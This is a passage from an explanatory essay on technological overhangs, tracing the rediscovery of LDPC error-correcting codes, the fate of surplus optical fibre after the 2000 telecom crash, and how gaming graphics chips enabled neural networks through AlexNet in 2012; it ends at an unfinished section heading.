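A different invention revived the subject. In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, who came from electronics rather than coding theory, presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva with their colleague Punya Thitimajshima. A turbo encoder runs the message through two simple convolutional encoders, one of which receives the bits in scrambled order. Two decoders then pass estimates back and forth, much as bits and checks do in Gallager's scheme. The code performed about 0.7 dB from Shannon's limit. Many experts assumed that the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

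Meanwhile, the physicist David MacKay and the computer scientist Radford Neal were experimenting with codes based on very sparse random matrices, and eventually realised they had reinvented Gallager's codes and his decoder. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (1996), they tested codes with blocks of about 13,000 to 65,000 bits, which came almost as close to the Shannon limit as turbo codes did. Decoding took about 800 operations per message bit. Daniel Spielman, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, independently found similar codes at about the same time.

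| Year | Code | Gap to Shannon's limit | Power above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Voyager's concatenated code | 2.5 dB | 78% |
| 1993 | Turbo code | 0.7 dB | 17% |
| 1996 | LDPC codes tested by MacKay and Neal | slightly more than turbo codes | – |
| 2001 | Irregular LDPC code, blocks of 10 million bits | 0.04 dB | 1% |

The 2001 code is irregular, meaning some of its bits take part in many more checks than others. Costello and Forney were surprised that Gallager's design needed no other change to get so close. The gaps in the table come from tests with different rates and error targets, so small differences mean little.

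### From burden to advantage

Gallager's decoder is slow on a machine that does one thing at a time, because each round requires thousands of small calculations. But the calculations for different bits don't depend on one another within a round, so a chip with enough circuits can do them all at once. Gallager sketched such a parallel decoder in 1962, but it needed a number of adders and other components proportional to the length of the block, and each component was then a separate expense.

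The first published LDPC decoder chip came forty years later. Blanksby and Howland (2002), in *A 690-mW 1-Gb/s … Low-Density Parity-Check Code Decoder*, gave each of 1,024 bits and 512 checks its own circuit and connected them with wires that followed Tanner's graph. The chip completed one round per clock tick. At 64 million ticks per second and 64 rounds per block, it processed a billion bits per second on less than a watt. In each round, the code's 3,328 connections between bits and checks each carried one estimate in each direction, for a total of 6,656 estimates. At the same clock speed, a processor that computed one estimate per tick would have been 6,656 times slower.

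Turbo decoders can't use parallel circuits as easily, because each step through a block depends on the step before. Blanksby and Howland made what they called a crude comparison with a published turbo decoder, adjusting for its older manufacturing process. Their figures imply that the LDPC chip handled about 18 times as many bits per second for each square millimetre of silicon. The many small, separate calculations that had ruled the method out in 1962 made it faster than its main rival in 2002. But the chip could decode only one code, and its 26,624 wires for carrying estimates took up so much room that only half of its area held working circuits.

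Patents on turbo codes gave engineers another reason to consider LDPC codes, which were free to use. The tutorial *LDPC Codes* lists the satellite television standard DVB-S2, Wi-Fi, 5G and Ethernet as using them. In 2006 Costello and Forney still thought that Reed–Solomon codes were probably the most widely deployed. According to *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013), LDPC codes had become the most widely used method of correcting errors at the receiver. Adoption therefore took no more than about 17 years after the rediscovery.

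### When decoding became affordable

Costello and Forney say nobody wanted LDPC codes in the 1960s and 1970s because the codes were much too complex for the available technology. They find it harder to explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s. Other scientific papers have also gone unread for decades, but Gallager recorded how fast his decoder ran on a particular computer, so we can make a rough estimate of when the codes became worth using.

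The starting point is 126 message bits per second on a 7090 in 1962. Costello and Forney reckon that technology became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006, which is a doubling every 1.75 years. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grew at this pace throughout. A decoder that must handle *r* bits per second, on a machine costing a fraction *f* of the price of a 7090, then becomes possible in about the year

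1962 + 1.75 × log₂(*r* / 126*f*)

| Use | Bits per second | Budget | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow deep-space probe of the 1960s | 512 | one mainframe | 1966 |
| Fast deep-space link | 1,000,000 | one mainframe | 1985 |
| Telephone modem | 9,600 | a thousandth of a mainframe | 1990 |

The first date is too early in practice, because it assumes a whole mainframe for each probe and blocks of only 500 bits, which are too short to get much of the codes' benefit. The other two dates depend heavily on how fast computing power improved. If it doubled every two years instead, they would move to 1988 and 1994.

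Purpose-built hardware could have brought the second date forward. NASA's standard concatenated code of the 1970s took about as much computation to decode as a turbo code, so an agency able to decode it could perhaps have decoded turbo codes too. But building such decoders compactly was still difficult in 1990. That year Kevin Karplus filed a patent, owned by the satellite maker Space Systems/Loral, for a chip based on Tanner's decoder. In *Semi-Systolic Architecture for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes*, Karplus (1992) judged that fitting a separate processor for every node on one chip was difficult or impossible, even for a 73-bit code. He instead passed the data through a smaller set of circuits in sequence.

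By about 1992 the computation required was no longer a good reason for a space agency to ignore the codes. When the main antenna of the Galileo spacecraft failed to open, engineers reprogrammed it to use a powerful convolutional code with 16,384 (2¹⁴) states. The decoder on the ground had to update every state for each message bit, which took at least twenty times as many operations as the 800 that LDPC codes needed. Individual researchers could have tested long codes by then too. MacKay (1999), in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices*, reports that decoding a block typically took a few seconds on a Sparc 1, a desktop workstation that went on sale in 1989.

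### What the experts missed

One reason for the neglect was a mistaken belief about the computational cutoff rate, above which decoders that search through a convolutional code step by step become too slow to use. According to MacKay, many people came to believe that no practical code of any kind could exceed this rate. But Gallager had already calculated in his paper that a long code with a rate of 1/2 could cope with a channel that flips 7 percent of its bits. The code's rate was above that channel's cutoff rate of about 0.40 and below its capacity of about 0.63. His calculation was not a complete proof, because it ignored the loops through which evidence returns to its source, but it gave readers a good reason to doubt the supposed barrier.

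Coding theorists were also focused on other kinds of code. Most textbooks of the period covered only algebraic codes, whose designers tried to make the codewords as different from one another as possible. *Two Lectures on Iterative Coding and Statistical Mechanics* notes that nobody took random codes seriously for practical use before turbo codes. Gallager suggested to MacKay and Neal that people had perhaps assumed concatenated codes were better in practice. Concatenated codes did work well. A perfect code would have saved at most 44 percent of the power that Voyager's code needed, so engineers had only a moderate incentive to search old papers for a better one.

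When people recognized the value of Gallager's codes depends on what counts as recognition. Tanner was working on the idea by 1981, and Space Systems/Loral had put some money into it by 1990. Both had seen that the decoder could be cheap to build, but neither had shown that it could bring a code close to Shannon's limit, the benefit that later made LDPC codes so valuable. The better date for recognition of that benefit is 1996, or 1995 if one counts from Spielman's thesis.

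A reasonable guess is that decoding became affordable for deep-space communication in about 1980. If so, the codes were too expensive for about 20 of the 36 years between Gallager's thesis and their rediscovery, and affordable but overlooked for the other 16. The 1980 estimate could be wrong by ten years in either direction, so the codes might have been overlooked for as few as 6 years or as many as 26. For modems and other mass-market equipment, decoding probably became affordable only between 1990 and the rediscovery, so the codes were overlooked there for at most about six years and possibly not at all.

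## Surplus optical fibre after the telecom crash of 2000

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their traffic needed. Their share prices fell from 2000, dozens of them went bankrupt, and new owners bought some of the cables for less than a twentieth of their original cost. Over the next decade, businesses found uses for part of the spare capacity. Everyone in the telecommunications industry knew about the spare fibre, whereas coding theorists had forgotten Gallager's codes, so the fibre is a doubtful example of an overhang that people failed to notice.

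### The boom and its favourite statistic

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as flashes of laser light. The strand is cheap, but digging a trench and getting permission to dig are expensive, so companies put many more strands in each trench than they needed. They left the extra strands dark, meaning without the lasers and receivers required to carry data.

The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002), put the new companies' spending at $50 billion or more. In 1997 the financier Gary Winnick raised $750 million in 70 days for a cable between the United States and Europe, the first part of his company Global Crossing's network, and quickly found buyers for its capacity. Level 3, a Colorado company, raised a reported $6.5 billion before it had put any of its fibre into use. Each newcomer could reasonably argue that the latest equipment would let it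 charge the lowest prices. But by 2002 about 16 advanced networks crossed the United States, three times as many as two years earlier, and they could not all undercut one another.

Investors also relied on a false statistic. UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report. In a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen found that WorldCom was the government's only source. People familiar with UUNet told him that it had routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, but denied meaning to mislead anyone.

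The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online and traffic grew about tenfold each year.

### Odlyzko's measurements

Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T Labs, collected what traffic data they could find and reported in 1998 that growth had fallen back to roughly 100 percent a year. Most internet companies kept their figures secret, so much of the evidence was indirect. But Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic refuted the popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and about 17-million-fold in six years. If it had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's internet users, generously estimated at 500 million, would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems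 that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

The link between SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, and the United States gave Odlyzko a partial test of whether traffic was growing slowly only because capacity was scarce, as builders could argue. In December 1998, SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link. Traffic grew a little faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic grew by 88 percent a year while capacity grew by 165 percent. This is evidence against the builders' hope that extra capacity would create its own traffic, although one academic link cannot represent the whole internet.

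The builders' second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* puts the internet's share of the network's bandwidth at only about a tenth at the end of 1997. The table uses his shares and growth rates to project the next four years.

| Use | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Bandwidth four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
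| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The total grows fourfold, which matches his estimate of how much demand actually grew. If the internet had doubled every three months, total demand would have grown more than 6,500-fold.

Odlyzko later asked members of a network operators' mailing list whether they had believed the popular figure for internet traffic growth, and summarised the answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010). Newcomers and people at small companies had tended to believe it. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but said nothing in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim helped them get money for equipment. Late in 2000, Odlyzko persuaded managers of AT&T's internet service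 that traffic was only doubling each year. Many of them seemed disappointed, although this slower growth meant that AT&T was gaining market share.

### Many signals in one strand

While companies were burying new cable, engineers were multiplying the amount of data each fibre could carry. Early systems sent one signal through a fibre. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends several at once, each at a different wavelength of infrared light, much as radio stations broadcast on different frequencies.

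*Wavelength Division Multiplexing* (1999), in *MIT Technology Review*, explains why this simple idea took so long to become practical. Light fades after a couple of hundred kilometres of glass, so long lines needed regenerators, which converted the light to an electrical signal, strengthened it and used it to drive a new laser. A light detector cannot distinguish wavelengths, so each wavelength would have needed its own filter and regenerator. In the late 1980s, engineers developed an amplifier made of fibre containing erbium. Weak light passing through it makes the erbium atoms emit more light of the same wavelength, so one amplifier can strengthen all the signals together without mixing them.

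Carriers began using wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) in the mid-1990s with four wavelengths per fibre. The equipment maker Ciena delivered a commercial system with 16 in 1996, and its rival Lucent delivered one with 80 in 1998. Carriers could often add WDM to cables they already owned, which was much cheaper than laying new ones.

Odlyzko estimated that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew about fivefold and the amount each strand could carry about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) contributed far more to the surplus than laying new fibre did. Without it, capacity would have grown only slightly more than demand.

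They also had a precedent for optimism. In the late 1980s people had complained of a glut of fibre, but by 1999 carriers had put most of the spare fibre into use.

### Dark fibre and falling prices

By 2002 only 2.7 percent of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, according to figures Dreazen quotes from the research firm TeleGeography. *An unsolved mystery*, in *Laser Focus World*, cites a TeleGeography estimate that carriers had lit 10 percent of the channels in the 10 percent of fibres that carried traffic, or about 1 percent of potential capacity. In late 2002, traffic on the whole US internet backbone averaged about 300 billion bits per second, less than half of what one strand with 80 channels could carry.

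These percentages make the waste look greater than it was. Carriers had good reason to put up to 432 strands in a cable, because digging a second trench would have cost far more than the extra glass. Networks also need spare capacity for busy hours and broken cables. The surplus was smaller under the sea, where cables had fewer strands. Carriers had lit about 22 percent of the potential capacity across the Atlantic.

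Prices are a better measure of the glut. In 1997 a connection from New York to London that carried 155 million bits per second cost about $14 million upfront and at least $250,000 a year. By 2002 it cost $350,000 upfront and $15,000 a year. The builders had expected prices to fall, but not by 97 percent in five years, and many could no longer pay the interest on their debts. According to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in *Communications of the ACM*, there had been more than 60 telecommunications bankruptcies by 2002. Global Crossing went bankrupt that January, owing $12.4 billion, and WorldCom followed in July.

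### Who bought the cables

The cheapest sale was probably of a transatlantic cable system owned by the bankrupt company 360networks. It agreed to sell the system for $17 million to Columbia Ventures, an investment firm best known for aluminium. The system had cost $800 million, according to *360 Networks agrees to sell US-Ireland cable for $17m* in *The Irish Times*. The Indian company Videsh Sanchar Nigam Ltd (VSNL) bought the undersea network of the American conglomerate Tyco for $130 million. Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network* quotes an estimate that the network had cost about $3 billion to build.

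Global Crossing is harder to value. *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003), in *Lightwave*, reports that Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the company, which implies a price of about $407 million for all the shares. The company still had $200 million of debt, down from roughly $11 billion, so the price of the whole business, including debt, was about $600 million. Estimates of the network's cost range from nearly $4 billion (*Global Crossing Moves Along*, in *Light Reading*) to $7 billion (*Lightwave*'s 2002 report of the first agreement to sell the company).

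| Network | Cost to build | Sale price | Price as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360networks' transatlantic cable | $800 million | $17 million | 2% |
| Tyco's undersea network | about $3 billion | $130 million | 4% |
| Global Crossing | $4 billion to $7 billion | about $600 million, including debt | 9% to 15% |

Some buyers resold the capacity at low prices. In 2003 Columbia's new cable company and a partner offered businesses a way to copy their data across the Atlantic for what they claimed was 80 percent less than usual, according to *CNT Goes Cheap-Sea Diving* (2003), in *Network Computing*. VSNL wanted its network partly to serve India's computing and outsourcing firms, according to Rediff's *VSNL completes Tyco acquisition* (2005).

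Others wanted fibre for their own use. According to WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own*, the journalist Om Malik followed up a Google job advertisement and discovered that the company had been quietly buying dark fibre for about a year at "pennies on the dollar". Google told *Light Reading* in 2006 that it needed the fibre to connect its data centres, according to Data Center Knowledge. The share of American academic research institutions with a dark-fibre link to their internet provider rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 47 percent in 2011. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* credits the surplus with much of the fall in bandwidth prices that made cloud computing (renting distant computers) a workable business.

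Much of the surplus fibre stayed unused. In 2011 companies installed 19 million miles of new fibre in the United States, the most since 2000, partly because the old cables did not reach the buildings and towns that now needed service.

### How an expense became an advantage

The original owners had to recover the cost of digging from their customers. At an interest rate of, say, 8 percent, an $800 million cable costs $64 million a year to finance, while the same cable bought for $17 million costs about $1.4 million. Columbia could therefore make money at prices that had ruined 360networks. On land, the second owner could also add capacity by buying only the equipment to light the extra strands, which had earned the first owner nothing.

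This is an unusual cost inversion. Electric motors and computation became cheaper for everyone, but nobody recovered the money spent on digging to lay fibre, and shareholders and lenders bore the loss. The new owners still had to pay to run the networks. Global Crossing cut its operating expenses by about 63 percent between early 2001 and its exit from bankruptcy in December 2003, according to Lightwave, but they still came to just over $700 million a year. When VSNL bought Tyco's network, Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography warned that undersea cables were expensive to maintain and that a low purchase price did not guarantee a profit.

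### Whether anyone overlooked the fibre

The capability was ready by 1996, when Ciena delivered its 16-channel system. The surplus became cheap in about 2001, and outside buyers had committed money by 2002, so they took a year or so at most to notice. *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that more than 60 firms initially expressed interest in the company. The company's creditors turned down $750 million for 79 percent of it in May 2002 and accepted a much lower offer in August. Bidders knew what was for sale but doubted that it would earn much soon.

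They had good reason for doubt. If potential capacity grew 500-fold and demand fourfold, capacity had outgrown demand by a factor of 125. Even if total demand had doubled every year, it would have needed about seven years (log₂ 125) to catch up, and it was growing more slowly than that. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the network was about full in 1997 and that owners would light every strand. But it explains why the slump could last most of a decade even if everyone was paying attention.

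Some of the later uses were also impossible in 2002. Fewer than 10 percent of American homes had a fast internet connection, so cheap capacity between cities could not bring films to most households. For those uses, the fibre was like the spare computers in the 2010 argument about AI, which could not do more until somebody wrote the software.

Gasoline is a clearer example of value that nobody had overlooked, because the value did not exist until there were engines to burn the fuel. American refiners in the late nineteenth century distilled crude oil mainly to make kerosene for lamps. The process also produced gasoline, which was too volatile for ordinary lamps, so refiners sold some of it as a solvent or stove fuel and burned or dumped much of the rest. In the early twentieth century, cars created an enormous demand for it.

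The surplus fibre is an intermediate case between gasoline and Gallager's codes. Companies could have used it at once to copy data between cities or connect data centres, and some soon did. It became valuable for home video later, as gasoline did for cars. The clearest failure to notice came before the crash, when investors ignored published evidence that traffic was growing too slowly to pay for the cables.

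### The comparison with AI data centres

In 2025 and 2026, writers often compared the fibre boom with spending on AI data centres. *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), from IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, compares the fibre build-out with plans by large technology companies to spend between $364 billion and $400 billion. The comparison can be used to warn about overbuilding or to reassure readers that even a crash would leave behind something useful.

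Walsh (2026) argues in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem* that buried cable could sit unused until customers came, but that servers do not last long enough for this. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note, agrees that short-lived equipment makes up a larger share of the cost than it did in the telecom boom. It adds that companies are paying for most of this equipment from their current income, which makes a wave of bankruptcies like that of 2002 less likely.

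There is less evidence on how long the chips keep their value. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an analysis of bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to earn digital currency. In that analysis, early graphics chips stopped earning money after about five quarters, and recent specialised chips lasted about four years. AI chips probably lose value more slowly, because a miner's share of a fixed reward shrinks whenever rivals add machines, while an AI chip performs as many calculations as before, however many chips other companies buy.

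Still, old chips become obsolete in a way that dark fibre does not. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, new chips will offer about 11 times as much for the same money after seven years. A bankruptcy sale can reduce the price of an old chip to almost nothing, but its owner must still pay for electricity. Once the electricity for a calculation costs more than renting a new chip to do it, the old chip is not worth using even if it was free. Dark fibre uses no power, and better equipment at its ends can make it more useful than when it was new.

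Fibre systems can become obsolete too. Operators retired the first transatlantic fibre cable in about 2002, after some 14 years, because a single wavelength on a newer cable carried about 18 times as much as the whole old one. And data centres include buildings and grid connections that should outlast several generations of chips. A buyer after a crash might get those cheaply and install new processors, much as the buyers of dark fibre installed new lasers. Nobody had been able to test this by 2026, because AI computing power was scarce.

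## Graphics chips and neural networks, 2001 to 2012

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. By 1990 such networks could read handwritten digits, but most computer vision researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when a network trained on two graphics cards won a photo recognition contest by a wide margin. As with the dark fibre, other people had already paid for the hardware, by buying cards to play video games. Telephone companies had laid the fibre to carry data, but nobody designed the first graphics chips for neural networks.

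### What a neural network computes

Each unit of a network, called a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that reads digits, the first inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit.

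The weights start out random. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, working from the last layer back to the first. For example, imagine a network with one neuron in each of two layers, without the simple function that neurons usually apply. An input of 2 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 and then by a weight of 3, giving an output of 3. The right answer is 2, so the output is too high by 1.

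1. The second weight received an input of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so a small change in this weight changes the output by the same amount.
2. The first weight received an input of 2, and its effect then passes through the second weight. A small change in it changes the output by 2 × 3 = 6 times as much.
3. The program lowers each weight in proportion to its effect. With a step size of 0.02, the second weight falls by 0.02 to 2.98 and the first by 0.12 to 0.38.
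4. The output is now 2 × 0.38 × 2.98, or about 2.26, which is closer to 2.

A real network repeats these steps for millions of weights and many training examples. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, and each weight needs about three multiplications per example. The operations are nearly all the same, and those within a layer don't depend on one another.

### Early success and declining interest

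David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, though others had discovered it earlier. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* how Yann LeCun, who was working with Hinton in Toronto, then applied it to convolutional networks. These use the same few weights on every small patch of an image. A network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere, and it has far fewer weights to learn.

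By the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with LeCun's technology. At one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Customers noticed early on that neural networks were worth using for small, simple images.

Neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and researchers had several reasons to give up on them. One was that even on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, more complex methods always seemed to beat plain networks, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). Many researchers turned to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin.

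Adding layers did not seem to help either. In backpropagation, the correction to an early weight is a product of factors from all the later layers. If each factor is a quarter, five layers shrink the correction to about a thousandth, and the early layers hardly learn. Many people concluded that deep networks, those with many layers, could not learn from random starting weights. Researchers might have tested this by training for much longer, but training a large network could already take months on an ordinary computer.

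Many vision researchers also objected to neural networks on principle, because they believed that a person who understood the task should design a vision system by hand. As late as about 2012, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### Why a chip for games suits the arithmetic

A three-dimensional game must calculate the colour of every pixel many times a second, and it can calculate most pixels independently. A graphics chip, or GPU, therefore contains many small processors that perform the same instructions on different data. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores and devotes much of its area to fast memory and to circuits that control which instructions run next.

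The arithmetic of a neural network has the same form as the arithmetic for drawing pixels. If a computer handles many examples together, it can compute a whole layer with one matrix multiplication, multiplying a table of weights by a table of inputs. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so hundreds of processors can work on different entries at once.

But moving data onto the card is slow. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that multiplying two matrices of a million numbers each took about 20 milliseconds, and that only 0.5 percent of that time was spent on arithmetic. Neural networks mostly avoid this problem because the weights can stay on the card throughout training.

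### Faster training, 2001 to 2011

In 2001, graphics cards for personal computers became programmable to a limited degree. Anyone who wanted to use one for other work had to express the calculation as drawing an image. Ilie's *Optical Character Recognition on Graphics Hardware*, from the early 2000s, describes a method that multiplies matrices by drawing their numbers as colours on a stack of rectangles. The method was as fast as a good program on an ordinary processor, but each number had only 8 bits of precision instead of 32. Ilie still saw an opportunity, because the card usually sat idle while a computer was recognising text.

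In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) describe a network that finds text in images. It ran about 20 times as fast on a graphics card as on an ordinary processor, and loading the data took nearly nine-tenths of the remaining time. They used the card only to run the finished network, not to train it.

Graphics cards sped up training less at first. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) reported that an Nvidia card trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons 3.3 times as fast as a Pentium 4 processor. But Intel's mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as well-written code on the processor. An ATI card was about twice as fast as Nvidia's, but its lower precision doubled the network's error rate. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*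 (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) showed how to turn the computations of convolutional networks like LeCun's into matrix multiplications too.

Programming the cards became much easier in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its chips in a language like C. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific computing in mind rather than neural networks. Investors doubted the market was big enough, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009, then fell for three years.

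Some machine-learning researchers quickly took up graphics chips. Raina and colleagues used them to train networks on unlabelled images 12 to 72 times as fast as on a two-core processor, with the largest gains for the largest networks. They could train a network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks, and they estimated that earlier networks of the same type had 1.6 to 3.8 million. Hinton's group got good results in speech recognition the same year. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, but the company refused when he asked for a free one.

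Cireşan and colleagues then tested whether deep networks had just needed more training. They used ordinary backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm", and stretched and rotated the MNIST digits to create a nearly endless supply of training examples. Their best network had 12 million weights and got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, or 0.35 percent. It trained for 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The same training would have taken about six months on the processor. The previous record was 0.39 percent, only four digits worse, but the old method had matched or beaten much more complicated ones.

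| Year | Group | Task | Speed-up over an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Oh and Jung | Running a text detector | about 20 |
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | Training a small digit reader | up to 3.3 |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | Training on unlabelled images | 12 to 72 |
| 2010 | Cireşan and colleagues | Training deep digit readers | 40 |

The rows compare different cards, programs and processors, so they give only a rough picture of progress. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), from the Swiss group, reported that graphics chips gave a speedup of more than 50 times. One of the group's convolutional networks won four image-recognition contests that year. The contests used fairly small collections of images, and most of the field carried on as before.

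### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories, which Fei-Fei Li and her students completed in 2009. The following year she started an annual contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The winner in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent, and the 2011 winner did only slightly better. Both winners used support vector machines.

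In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, including two trained on extra ImageNet pictures. A single network trained without the extra pictures still had an error rate of only 18.2 percent.

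That network had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining it, according to Hsu. Some experienced researchers were not convinced when he presented the results that October. Within months, Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million, and over the next year or two most of the field switched to neural networks. Nvidia's chips became the standard hardware for neural networks, and AI developers had large stocks of these chips and of text before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

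### How the expense became an advantage

Neural networks had two demanding requirements, and each became an advantage once it was easier to meet. The first was a vast number of identical multiplications, which made them slow on an ordinary processor but let them run faster on a graphics chip than rival methods could. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several other methods for their graphics card, including support vector machines and decision trees, but rejected them because those methods had to fetch data from memory too often.

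Neural networks also needed labelled examples. They kept improving with more data if they were also made larger, whereas a method that learns all it can from ten thousand pictures gains little from a million more. LeCun's 1998 document reader was quite similar in design to AlexNet but had 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many.

Neither cost would have fallen so far if neural network researchers had been the only customers. Engineers had built special machines for neural networks since the 1980s, but Steinkraus and colleagues wrote from experience that such hardware was usually expensive, unreliable and obsolete within a few years. A good graphics card cost $200 to $500 in 2005, and gamers' purchases funded a faster generation every year or two. The photographs came from the web, where people had posted them for their own reasons. Li first calculated that student helpers would need more than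 18 years to label them. She finished in about two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

### The hardware lottery and Moravec's forecast

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are its main example of an idea that lost for decades. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory, so they are poorly suited to the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on. Some researchers pointed out in the 1980s that networks needed massively parallel machines. But many parallel machines of the time suited the logic-based AI then popular, and their makers could not keep improving them without a consumer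 market.

In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster machines. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that computer vision programs would need about 1 billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. The best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few trillion, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected cheap machines to be fast enough in the 2020s, and he thought AI would have to wait for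 them.

AlexNet fits his emphasis on access well. Supercomputers existed long before 2012, but few people would have let a student use one for a year to test an unfashionable idea. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, which a student could use without anyone's permission.

Hooker and Moravec disagree about how much luck was involved. If ordinary processors had been the only option, and had doubled in speed for the same money every two years, they would have taken about 11 years to close the 40-fold gap that Cireşan and colleagues measured in 2010. On that estimate, the luck of having graphics chips made neural networks succeed about a decade sooner, but they would have succeeded anyway. The estimate is rough because, as Hooker points out, nobody can rerun history with different chips. She also warns that today's chips could hold back other ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design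 for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

### Better methods or more pictures

Another explanation for the delay is that the training methods and data did not exist yet, so researchers before 2012 weren't overlooking anything. AlexNet did use newer methods. Its neurons changed negative sums of their inputs to zero and left positive sums unchanged, a function that does not shrink corrections to positive sums as they pass back through the layers. In one test, a small network with such neurons learned six times as fast as one with the older kind. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers for each training example so that the network can't rely on particular combinations of neurons. Without dropout, the network memorised too much of its training data.

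These methods mattered for ImageNet, but deep networks could learn without them. Cireşan and colleagues set a record with the older kind of neuron, random starting weights and no dropout. Before about 2008, the main obstacle to their experiment was the time it would have taken.

The case that the field lacked data is stronger. Until a few years before AlexNet, most labelled image collections had only tens of thousands of pictures, and a network with 60 million weights would have memorised them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". The Swiss group's contest victories support this view, because a fast network on small datasets did not persuade the field.

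But ImageNet was late partly because few people thought such a collection was worth making. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far, and she later said that people "did not believe in data" before ImageNet. Amazon had launched Mechanical Turk a couple of years before she used it, so someone might have finished a similar collection around 2007. If so, perhaps two years of the wait for data came from people not seeing its value.

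### The four dates

Networks had been worth using for cheques since the 1990s, so these dates are for recognising photographs.

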